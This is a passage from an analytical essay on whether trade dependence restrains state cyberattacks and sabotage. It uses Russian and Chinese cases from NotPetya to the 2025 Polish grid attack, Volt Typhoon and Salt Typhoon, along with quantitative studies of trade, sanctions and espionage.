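The United States did once impose a penalty that hurt, in April 2018, when it sanctioned the aluminium producer Rusal and its main shareholder, Oleg Deripaska, giving Russian hacking as one of several reasons. The world price of aluminium rose by as much as a third within two weeks, and European manufacturers complained. Because the sanctions had raised costs for Western industries, the Treasury soon softened them, then lifted them in January 2019 after Deripaska gave up control of the company.

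The Czech government also imposed a costly penalty, but it acted late. In April 2021, more than six years after the explosion at Vrbětice, it announced its findings and excluded Russia's state nuclear company from bidding to build a reactor.

A Russian planner could have estimated the chance of serious punishment from this record. By mid-2021, no government had cut off a large part of Russia's trade for long in response to any of eight cyber operations (Estonia, the two attacks on Ukraine's grid, the American election, NotPetya, Triton, the Winter Olympics and SolarWinds). A standard rule for short records adds one to the number of times something happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. Here that gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10 percent. If q, the chance that partners act, is 10 percent, the trading state in the first section's table still attacks,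 but only by a narrow margin.

The estimate is crude because it leaves out planners' judgments about why each response had been weak. But it uses only what Russia could have known at the time, so it is not an after-the-fact rationalization. Russia's record before 2022 is therefore strong evidence that trade alone does not restrain a state, but much weaker evidence that a credible threat to cut trade would fail, because nobody had made such a threat over hacking.

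Western governments warned publicly from late 2021 that an invasion of Ukraine would bring severe sanctions, and Russia invaded anyway. Either its leaders did not believe the warnings, which is plausible given the mild Western response to its annexation of Crimea and Europe's need for Russian gas, or they wanted Ukraine enough to accept the sanctions. In the second case, even a credible threat to cut trade would have failed, at least for a goal this important to them.

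### NotPetya and the damage that came back

On 27 June 2017, GRU hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It copied itself between machines using stolen passwords and a leaked American hacking tool, so a company with one infected office in Ukraine could lose its computers around the world.

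The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million in the same year. The malware also reached Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Both said production had continued, and Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system.

Nye's entanglement relies on this harm (D in the calculation), but the harm did not prevent the attack. One reason may be that the GRU did not foresee the spread, in which case D was large but the planners thought it was small. Another possible reason is that the damage in Russia was small compared with $10 billion.

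The GRU may have learned from the spread. Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, observed in 2022 that Russia's newer data-wiping programs mostly stayed inside the networks the hackers had chosen. This could reflect concern for Russian firms, fear of drawing NATO into the war, or a wish to avoid wasting the programs.

### Operations during the war

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the American company Viasat's satellite network. Ukraine's military relied on the network, but so did customers elsewhere in Europe. A German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May. By then they had already imposed heavy sanctions for the invasion, so they had little left to add for the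 hack.

Russia was at war with Ukraine and had no trade there left to protect, yet only a small share of its cyberattacks on the country were destructive. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) cites a review in which denial-of-service attacks made up 75 to 85 percent of the cyberattacks on Ukraine and highly destructive wipers only 2 to 3 percent. Where hacking had little effect, Russia fired missiles at data centres and telecom sites. Some wiper attacks still did great harm. In December 2023, hackers wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had 24 million customers.

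Outside Ukraine, some of the damage has come from volunteers with modest skills. In December 2024 hackers cut the water pressure in the Danish village of Tureby to zero and then raised it sharply, bursting pipes. The control system's password was 1234. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists similar incidents in the United States and Spain, including the spoiling of 900 kilograms of meat at a plant near Los Angeles and a factory fire in Catalonia. One of the groups involved, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, has links to the GRU. Some of its members thought the GRU gave them too little support and left to form Z-Pentest, which specialises in industrial sabotage.

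Groups like these complicate the idea that trade restrains states. Volunteers who dislike taking orders do not weigh Russia's export revenue, and the government can deny responsibility for their attacks. It could still arrest them if it wanted the attacks to stop.

### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. Poland's energy sector had not suffered a purely destructive cyberattack before. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson.

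The hackers got into the wind and solar farms through internet-facing firewalls that had no second login step. They used default passwords to load corrupted software onto the controllers, causing some to restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, the hackers spent months stealing passwords before they tried to wipe the computers, but the plant's security software blocked the attempt. At the manufacturer, they used a different wiper, most of which was probably written by a language model.

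The hackers did more damage than Poland first disclosed. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 people. The hackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and homes stayed warm.

Officials disagreed about how much harm the attack could have done in Poland. A Polish minister spoke of a near blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska's more modest and detailed assessment found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid, but that the large plant's half a million customers could have lost heat. Losing heat in midwinter would still have endangered lives.

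Investigators quickly agreed that Russia was behind the cyberattack on Poland's energy grid, but disagreed about which agency was responsible. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, according to E&E News' *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*. CERT Polska traced the attackers' servers to a group that other researchers link to the FSB. On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain blamed the FSB's Centre 16, which intercepts communications. President Putin had called similar European accusations baseless the month before.

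The penalty came on the same day, six and a half months after the attack. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, its largest package of cyber sanctions so far. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, on top of more than 3,400 it had already sanctioned over the war. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the EU sanctions significantly raise the costs of Russia's conduct. That claim is hard to accept, because Europe had already stopped most of the trade it could have cut off as a penalty.

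### Did losing trade make Russia more aggressive?

Physical sabotage in Europe has become more frequent since 2022. The risk firm Dragonfly counted 59 incidents with possible links to Russia in 2023, 177 in 2024 and 194 in the first eight months of 2026 (Cole, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, 2026). The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, found that sabotage rose by 16 percent in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11 (The Insider, *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, 2026).

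These counts depend heavily on which incidents are included. Military drones that strayed across a border, a side effect of the war, make up over a third of Dragonfly's incidents. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that a stricter count found only four acts or attempted acts of sabotage in the first half of 2025, while Dragonfly's figures imply about 120 incidents in the first eight months of that year. Investigators often cannot identify who was responsible. Only three of the recent incidents tallied by Europe's main technology industry group had a known source, according to Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026).

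Russian cyber operations outside Ukraine are harder to rank, because since 2022 the hackers have chosen NATO targets more openly but done less total damage. The attack on Poland was a serious escalation against a NATO member, and nothing quite like it happened there before 2022. But Russian hackers had knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in 2015 and disrupted the Olympics in 2018, and no operation since 2022 has cost nearly as much as NotPetya.

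The timing of Russian sabotage does not fit well with the view that trade had been holding Russia back. If it had, sabotage should have jumped once the trade was gone. The EU's main bans on Russian oil were in force by February 2023, but Dragonfly counted three times as many incidents in 2024 as in 2023. By the stricter count, sabotage then fell sharply in early 2025, while trade with Europe was still shrinking.

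The choice of targets suggests that the campaign is tied to the war in Ukraine. More than half of the incidents that the IISS recorded between October 2025 and September 2026 hit the arms industry, transport or energy, and the chief targets since 2022 have been Germany and Poland, the main routes for supplies to Ukraine. Japan and Australia also imposed sanctions, but nobody has reported a similar campaign there. Distance may be part of the reason, but if Russia had simply lost its fear of economic punishment, it would have had as much reason to strike them as Germany and Poland.

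Staffing probably explains the delay. European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. According to Dragonfly, Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. Russian agencies now recruit petty criminals and vulnerable people online, some of whom do not know what is in the packages they carry. This system took time to build, but it then made sabotage cheap and easy to deny.

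Better defence, by contrast, makes attackers look more restrained than they are. Poland's heating plant kept running because its security software worked, and Ukrainian engineers, with foreign help, stopped another attack on their grid in April 2022. The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence of what the attackers were willing to do.

The loss of trade could still matter in ways that this record does not show. Losing it removed a penalty that European governments might otherwise have threatened after the attack on Poland. The war and the sanctions also began within days of each other, and both continue, so comparing dates cannot fully separate their effects.

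### Restraint toward NATO countries

Russia has fired thousands of missiles at Ukrainian cities and power stations, but in NATO countries it has relied on arson, hacking, drones and hired criminals. Some analysts expect this pattern to last. Dragonfly's most likely scenario for 2027 is frequent low-level sabotage without a direct military clash, which it gives a 40 percent chance.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA 2026), a Washington think tank, disagrees. It describes Russia's campaign as "biased toward escalation" and sees the main danger in what the campaign could lead to. Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, Henry Wilkinson, also sees increasing signs of lethal intent. The attack on Poland supports this view, since the attackers were apparently prepared to leave homes without heat in winter. But any account of the campaign also needs to explain why no Russian operation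 in a NATO country since 2022 has come close to the destruction in Ukraine.

Russia's remaining trade probably does little to restrain its sabotage in Europe. By late 2025 Russia supplied 1.0 percent of the EU's imports from outside the bloc, down from 9.2 percent in early 2022. The EU plans to stop buying Russian gas by the end of 2027 whether or not the sabotage stops. By Copeland's reasoning, trade with a fixed end date gives a government almost no reason to hold back. Russia has a great deal of trade to lose with China and India, but neither has threatened to punish it for sabotage in Europe.

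Military deterrence explains Russia's restraint toward the Baltic states better than trade does. The three countries shared an electricity grid with Russia until February 2025, and Russian operators controlled its frequency. Russia could have tried to cut them off in 2022, when they were among Ukraine's strongest supporters. A cutoff posed little risk to Russia's own territory of Kaliningrad, which shared the connection but had built enough power stations to run alone. Russia blacked out parts of Ukraine, which is outside NATO, but left the Baltic members of NATO connected. This is only one comparison, and Russia may also have held back because it could not have denied a cutoff, but trade cannot easily account for the difference.

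In July 2024, parcels with hidden incendiary devices caught fire at shipping depots in Germany, Poland and Britain, and one could have brought down a cargo plane. The United States had little trade with Russia left to threaten, but American officials reportedly warned the Kremlin that they would hold it responsible for a disaster in the air, and the fires stopped, at least for a time.

Another possible cause of the lull in early 2025 is that Russia's trade expectations had improved, because Donald Trump's government had opened talks with it about peace and new business ties. If so, the effect was brief, since the IISS recorded a new wave of 61 incidents between September and December 2025, while the talks were still going on.

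An obvious weakness of military deterrence is that NATO has never defined when sabotage amounts to an armed attack. Wilkinson told Cole that the limit is probably unclear to both Russia and NATO's members. That uncertainty lets Russia keep testing the limit, and *Russian Sabotage of NATO Infrastructure*, from the British think tank RUSI, interprets the campaign as a probe of the alliance's red lines. After a failed drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026, Germany blamed Russia and moved to close the Russian consulate in Bonn and the Russian cultural centre in Berlin.

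Europe can still make one large economic threat against Russia, which is to stop the tankers that carry Russian oil to Asia. Many of them leave from Baltic ports and pass through narrow straits between NATO countries. Dragonfly gives a 25 percent chance to a 2027 scenario in which Russian sabotage provokes cyber counterattacks and the interception of these ships. Stopping the tankers would cost Russia far more than sanctioning more officers would. It would also mean confronting Russian ships at sea, so European governments would need to be as ready for a military response as for a commercial one.

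## China, deep trade ties and hesitant punishment, 2015 to 2026

China exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024, more than any other country, and runs one of the world's largest programmes of cyberespionage. That makes it the hardest case for the idea that trade restrains hackers. Chinese hackers have broken into American phone companies, power utilities and water systems. No government has publicly blamed them for switching any of these off, and China has lost little trade over the intrusions.

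China's potential loss from trade penalties depends on which countries impose them. Its goods exports equal about 19 percent of its output, but its exports to the United States equal less than 3 percent of output. The American share of China's exports fell from about 19 percent in 2018 to about 15 percent in 2024. If Europe and Japan joined the United States in penalizing China, its loss could be several times larger.

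### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for the group that broke into infrastructure networks. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its first intrusions to mid-2021, on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking allies exposed the group in May 2023. Microsoft had medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

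Nine months later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI expressed high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment. In CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the three agencies confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

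The hackers usually got in through flaws in firewalls and routers and stole administrators' passwords. They then worked with the network's own management tools, which left little malware to find. After that they did almost nothing except return to copy the password database again. At one organisation they probably copied it from three servers over four years. At another they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

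The agencies had seen no sabotage, so they inferred the purpose from this behaviour. The inference is fairly strong, because spies normally copy documents and some of the victims were small organisations with few secrets worth stealing. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage toward preparing for disruptive attacks.

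China publicly blamed the intrusions on a criminal group, but at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 its officials linked them to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The newspaper called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted by SecurityWeek, but the Americans present took them as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

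American authorities have repeatedly disrupted the networks of hijacked devices that hide such operations. They took down Volt Typhoon's network of old home and office routers around the end of 2023. In August 2026 they disrupted another China-backed operation, which had used compromised internet-connected devices for years against key industries and federal agencies (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). But Volt Typhoon recovered, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports a three-year operation whose victims, according to unnamed sources, include Energy Department facilities. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that hundreds of infrastructure networks were infiltrated.

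### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a separate group that spies on telecommunications. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records from several American phone companies and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied information that police had requested under court orders. The White House later counted nine American companies among the victims. Reuters reported that the group also broke into a state's Army National Guard network. According to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), the group reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

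In January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan that it accused of direct involvement in the Salt Typhoon hacks of US telecom companies. That August the United States and a dozen allies named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. China rejected the accusations as unfounded.

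### Spying, sabotage and access in between

Salt Typhoon fits Nye's account because it was espionage, which Nye did not expect entanglement to prevent. It also did not break the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi, which covered only commercial theft. The United States spies through phone networks too. The NSA has copied foreign communications in bulk with the help of AT&T, a company on American soil, while China had to break in.

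Volt Typhoon is harder to classify. Planting access brings an attacker as little punishment as spying does, but it makes sabotage possible later. Fear of losing trade might keep China from blacking out an American city in an ordinary year, but it gives China hardly any reason not to prepare to do so.

Trade would also be a weak restraint when China was most likely to use the access, during a war over Taiwan. The war would cut most of the trade between China and the United States, so China would have little trade left to lose by attacking the power grid, and it might gain a great deal by slowing the movement of American troops.

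The access may be useful to China even if China never uses it. After the Americans found the intrusions, an ambiguous remark in Geneva was enough to turn them into a threat. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that China wants this leverage in peacetime as well as the ability to cause havoc in a war.

Nye's claim was about attacks that do damage, so none of this refutes it. But a government that counts only destructive attacks would miss most of the danger in Volt Typhoon. The same gap exists in the 2015 United Nations norm, under which states should not damage one another's infrastructure but are not clearly forbidden from entering it.

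### Weaponized interdependence

Nye treated economic ties as a shared risk that makes both sides more careful. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that many ties are lopsided and that some states can use them to coerce or watch others, which they call weaponized interdependence.

Their argument starts with how networks grow. A hundred banks connecting directly to one another would need 4,950 links, but only 100 if they all joined one central service. Each new bank then has a reason to join the service the others already use, and the service becomes harder to replace. Businesses build such hubs to save money, without any political aim.

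The hubs are mostly in the United States and Europe, and governments have legal power over companies on their territory. A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). It also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. The United States, for example, could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had no general power to make its internet companies cut other countries off.

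SWIFT, a messaging service for banks based near Brussels, illustrates both effects. It grew from some 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist groups' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Neither the EU nor the United States could easily have done this alone. Restoring the banks' access became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks.

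In the calculation B > D + p × q × S, the panopticon effect raises p, the chance of identifying a culprit, because investigators can follow payments and messages. The chokepoint effect raises S, the loss a partner can impose. A partner that controls a hub can impose a large loss even when the value of the trade is small.

Farrell and Newman also describe limits. Oil has too many sellers for any state to control a hub, and a state with little contact with world networks has little to fear from them. Using a hub against others encourages them to leave it. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, China concluded that it needed its own chip industry. Each use of a chokepoint may therefore reduce S in later years.

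### Dollars, chips and rare earths

The dollar gives the United States its broadest means of economic pressure. A Chinese company that pays a Brazilian supplier in dollars usually needs a bank with an account in New York, and the US Treasury can forbid American banks to deal with either side. China opened its own payment system for the yuan in 2015, but most world trade still uses other currencies. The United States has never cut off a large Chinese bank, which would leave American importers unable to pay for their goods.

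In October 2022 the United States used its next chokepoint, banning sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The ban also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including in Taiwan. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, added their own controls in 2023. The controls were meant to slow China's military and AI progress. They applied whether or not China restrained its hackers, so they gave it no reason to do so.

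In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, but kept export controls on the newer Blackwell chips. The United States could later withdraw this access, but Trump presented the decision as a matter of business and attached no condition about hacking.

China's best chokepoint is rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in car motors, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford and Suzuki had stopped some production lines for lack of parts. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, so the dollar value of this trade did not indicate how much damage its loss would do.

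The two governments escalated in the autumn of 2025. In September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule much like the American one for chips. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend most of these measures for a year. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that the two governments published no joint text, only separate summaries that largely agree.

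### The sanctions that did not come

On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid derailing the trade truce. The newspaper cited several American officials and others familiar with the matter, and added that the Trump administration would not impose major new export controls on China.

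Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The Treasury declined to comment when Axios asked about it, and an American official said only that the government wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". The official's list of China's promises covered fentanyl ingredients, farm purchases and rare earths, but not hacking. The story is probably right, since the government's conduct in the following year was consistent with it.

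The sanctions would have done little direct harm. An intelligence ministry keeps few assets in American banks, and the United States had sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies in 2016 without much effect. The US government worried about China's response, which could have included new limits on rare earths. If the United States would not risk even a mostly symbolic penalty, China had good reason to think the United States would not cut off trade over espionage.

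Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier US administrations had also gone quiet about China during trade negotiations, and that Washington could still use indictments, visa bans and cyberattacks. He thought it would be unfortunate if the pause became more than a short-term tactic. A year later, Washington has apparently not revived the plan.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) reports that China will keep suspending a 24 percent tariff and its export controls on certain critical minerals under the extension. The United States extended its own suspensions, including the rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms (Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, gives China's account). The two governments have not finished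 negotiating a proposed $60 billion package of tariff cuts. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also discussed with China a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

The truce has not stopped every American penalty. The table compares the responses to several kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | American response |
|---|---|
| Iranian breaches of critical infrastructure | Sanctions on five people in August 2026 |
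| North Korean remote workers defrauding employers | Sanctions on 10 people and one organisation |
| Theft of Google's AI secrets by an engineer with Chinese start-ups | Limits on American investment in five Chinese entities in October 2026 |
| Chinese spying on phone companies | Sanctions on one company in January 2025; wider sanctions shelved |
| Chinese access to infrastructure networks | Public warnings and takedowns of hijacked devices |
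| Unfair Chinese practices in the chip industry | New tariffs delayed until at least mid-2027 |

The United States still imposed sanctions over the theft of Google trade secrets during the truce, but the penalty was narrow. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had taken confidential files while working with two companies in China. The State Department sanctioned a start-up he had founded, one of its investors and three related entities under a 2023 law that requires sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China threatened unspecified "necessary measures", AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reported, but extended the truce three weeks later.

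This suggests that Washington could have imposed small penalties for Salt Typhoon without ending the truce. But China might have reacted more strongly to sanctions on a ministry than on a start-up, and the five entities matter little to its economy.

### The calculation for a very large trading state

China's size raises S but tends to lower q, as Japan's weak position in the rare-earths dispute suggested. The invented figures below show how the two effects can combine.

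| Case | B | D | p | q | S | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized trading state spies | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40 | 12.8 | Holds back |
| Very large trading state spies or plants access | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 100 | 4 | Goes ahead |
| The same large state causes a blackout in peacetime | 30 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 92 | Holds back |
| The same large state causes a blackout in a war that has already cut its trade | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Goes ahead |

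With these figures, trade restrains the mid-sized state from spying but not the very large one, although the large state has more than twice as much to lose. The large state would stop spying only if it thought the chance of punishment was above 1 in 8. A blackout changes the result because the victim would be angry enough to punish the attacker despite its own losses, and because the damage would spread. Canada's cyber agency expected a disruption of American infrastructure to affect Canada too.

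Two American decisions in 2021 suggest that China's size does lower q. In April Joe Biden's government imposed economic sanctions on Russia over the SolarWinds espionage. In July it led the EU, NATO and others in blaming hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers. The Chinese operation was more reckless than the Russian one because it left tens of thousands of organisations open to other criminals. The Justice Department charged four Chinese citizens over an earlier campaign, but the government imposed no sanctions on China. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian sanctions also punished election interference.

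The government cited Chinese theft, including hacking, as one reason for the tariffs that Trump imposed in 2018. The tariffs reduced trade but gave China little reason to change its conduct, because Biden kept most of them without tying their removal to China's hacking.

### Restraint or impunity

Supporters of Nye's view can point out that China has had access to American infrastructure for years and has not used it to cause damage. Iran, with far less trade to lose, has behaved differently. In July 2026, at least 12 American states reported attacks on water utilities, some of which lost pressure, and in August Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. Segal and Ferren (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, recount these attacks but consider China the greater threat.

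The trade war of spring 2025 supports part of this argument. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, high enough to stop much of the trade. China responded with its own tariffs and with licensing requirements for rare earth exports. These measures worked quickly, carried little risk of war, and could be withdrawn in return for concessions. A state without such an economic weapon might have found sabotage more attractive.

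The same episode weakens the claim that fear of losing American trade held China back, because China did not attack even during the several weeks when that trade was collapsing. Fear of American military retaliation explains its restraint at least as well. China may also be saving its access for later, since an attack would reveal where its hackers were and prompt the victims to remove them.

Critics argue that trade has let China go unpunished for everything short of destructive attacks. The record supports them on several points. Washington shelved its sanctions, and Volt Typhoon rebuilt its network after a takedown. Ferren and colleagues conclude that American deterrence efforts have not changed China's behaviour, and they want credible options for sanctions, export controls and joint action with allies. China also seems willing to use new tools in the same campaigns. In 2025 Chinese state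 hackers used Anthropic's Claude to run most of an espionage operation, and American officials did not publicly respond.

But trade may not be the main reason for the weak response. Governments rarely punish espionage severely, partly because they all engage in it. China might also continue spying even if it expected sanctions.

Trade may deter China from sabotage while also deterring the United States from punishing Chinese spying and the planting of access in its networks. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because officials described the trade-off to reporters, whereas the only evidence for the first is that no attack has happened. A new source of rare-earth magnets outside China would allow a better test of the second effect. If the United States could replace Chinese supplies and still did not punish another intrusion like Salt Typhoon, something other than trade would be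 holding it back.

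## Statistical studies of trade, sanctions and hacking, 2021 to 2026

North Korea, Russia and China differ in so many ways besides trade that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of trade. Statistical studies instead compare thousands of pairs of countries. They find that states under export sanctions spy more on the states that sanctioned them. They give much less support to the idea that trade restrains states, and they link only trade in similar goods to fewer attacks.

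Much of this work relies on the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), a catalogue of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Version 2.0 lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them and simple disruption 28 percent. Only 10.7 percent, about 46 incidents, were more serious attacks that degraded the victim's systems.

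### What two countries sell each other

William Akoto, a political scientist at American University, found in *International trade and cyber conflict* (2021) that inter-industry trade, in which countries exchange different goods, such as clothing for aircraft, was associated with more state-sponsored cyberattacks. Intra-industry trade, in which countries exchange similar goods, as when Germany and France sell each other cars, was associated with fewer.

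Akoto attributes the difference to the theft of know-how. A country that sells clothing and buys aircraft lacks the designs and production methods that aircraft makers own, and stealing them could help it build its own aircraft industry. Two countries that both make cars already have much of the same know-how, so each gains less by stealing from the other. In the calculation B > D + p × q × S, the kind of trade changes B, the gain from an operation, while the amount of trade changes S, the loss if partners retaliate. If punishment is unlikely, hacking can grow along with trade.

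Each effect varies with that kind of trade's share of the total, so a pair's trade mix can't be turned into a simple risk score. States with many high-tech industries, such as aerospace, computers and pharmaceuticals, also spied more. This fits poorly with the explanation that states spy because they lack know-how, since these states already own many secrets.

*Who spies on whom?* (Akoto, 2024) compared countries by the complexity of the products they make. In a global sample of country pairs, countries were less likely to spy on each other for economic secrets when their products differed more in complexity. Akoto argues that a secret is worth stealing only if the thief can use it. A country without engine factories or experienced metallurgists can do little with jet engine blueprints.

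One finding links hacking to differences between economies and the other to similarities. Both can hold if the gain from a theft depends on how much know-how the thief lacks and how much of it the thief could use. Suppose a clothing exporter lacks engine know-how worth 100 but could use only 2 percent of it, for a gain of 2. A country with a young aircraft industry lacks 60 and could use half, for a gain of 30. A country whose engines are nearly as good as the victim's lacks 10 and could use 90 percent, for a gain of 9. In this example, the most likely thief is a competitor that is somewhat behind. China's theft of jet engine data while a state-owned company was developing its own engine fits this pattern, but neither study tested this explanation.

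### Would less trade mean less theft?

American officials have defended tariffs on Chinese goods partly as a way to stop hacking. Akoto argued in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (2025) that cutting trade would not protect American secrets and might lead to more theft. Countries with overlapping advanced industries would still compete, and a state that could no longer buy a technology would have more reason to steal it.

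Akoto's main example is SolarWorld, an American maker of solar panels. Hackers stole its trade secrets in 2012, and Chinese companies then used the designs to develop competing products, which cost SolarWorld millions in sales. Akoto also mentions South Africa, which covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel, which secretly sought military technology during the arms embargoes of the 1960s.

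Akoto's answer to whether decoupling would make American innovations safer is "a definitive no", which is stronger than this evidence supports. The 2024 study compared pairs of countries with similar and dissimilar products, but did not track what happened after two countries cut their trade. Akoto also cites South Africa and Israel, but they wanted weapons, which suppliers restrict even when relations are good. These examples were chosen because they fit the argument, and they leave out sanctioned states that stole nothing.

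Only a few states have the skilled hackers to act on such motives year after year. According to American University's summary of *Cyber Conflict as Statecraft*, a 2026 article by Akoto, a lasting hacking programme has large fixed costs because a government must build technical skill and organise dedicated units before it sees results. Once those units prove useful, their operations become routine. In data on state-linked incidents from 2000 to 2020, states with low or middling capability were unlikely to attack persistently, and the likelihood rose sharply among the most capable. States that had begun to attack persistently rarely stopped.

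The study found that a country's openness to trade did not reliably predict whether it attacked persistently. This is the most direct test so far of whether trading states hold back, and the result goes against the claim that they do. But openness does not measure which partners a state depends on or whether those partners would punish it. The study also measured how regularly states attacked, not how much harm they did, so a state that spied every month without damaging anything would count as persistent.

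### Website attacks after sanctions

Sanctions might also provoke a state to retaliate online, even when it has nothing to steal. Philipp Lutscher of the University of Oslo tested this in *Digital Retaliation?* (2021) using data on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Lutscher detected the attacks from internet traffic, so the data include attacks that never made the news.

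After Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2014, cyberattacks rose against several of the countries that imposed the sanctions. Lutscher then looked at every sanction that the United States and the EU threatened or imposed between 2008 and 2016, and found no clear pattern. But attacks on the United States did rise systematically after sanctions against technologically advanced countries.

The last result is weaker than the others, because a researcher who divides the data after finding no overall effect has more chances to find a pattern by luck. It is still plausible, since a government without capable hackers cannot retaliate online. Traffic data also show the target of a flood of traffic more clearly than its source, so the attackers could have been intelligence officers or private citizens who resented the sanctions. Even so, the absence of a general rise in attacks is evidence against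 the idea that any state with less to lose will respond with attacks.

### Export sanctions and espionage

The most detailed study of sanctions and spying is *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026), from Dankook University in South Korea. Yoo and Lee asked whether a state spies more on countries that refuse to sell to it. Each observation is a directed dyad-year, meaning one state's conduct toward one other state in one year, so China's spying on the United States in 2010 and American spying on China in 2010 are counted separately. Nearly 200 states make more than 37,000 ordered pairs a year, and the main model covers 711,044 observations from 2001 to 2020. The DCID dataset has only about 264 espionage incidents, so almost every observation is a zero.

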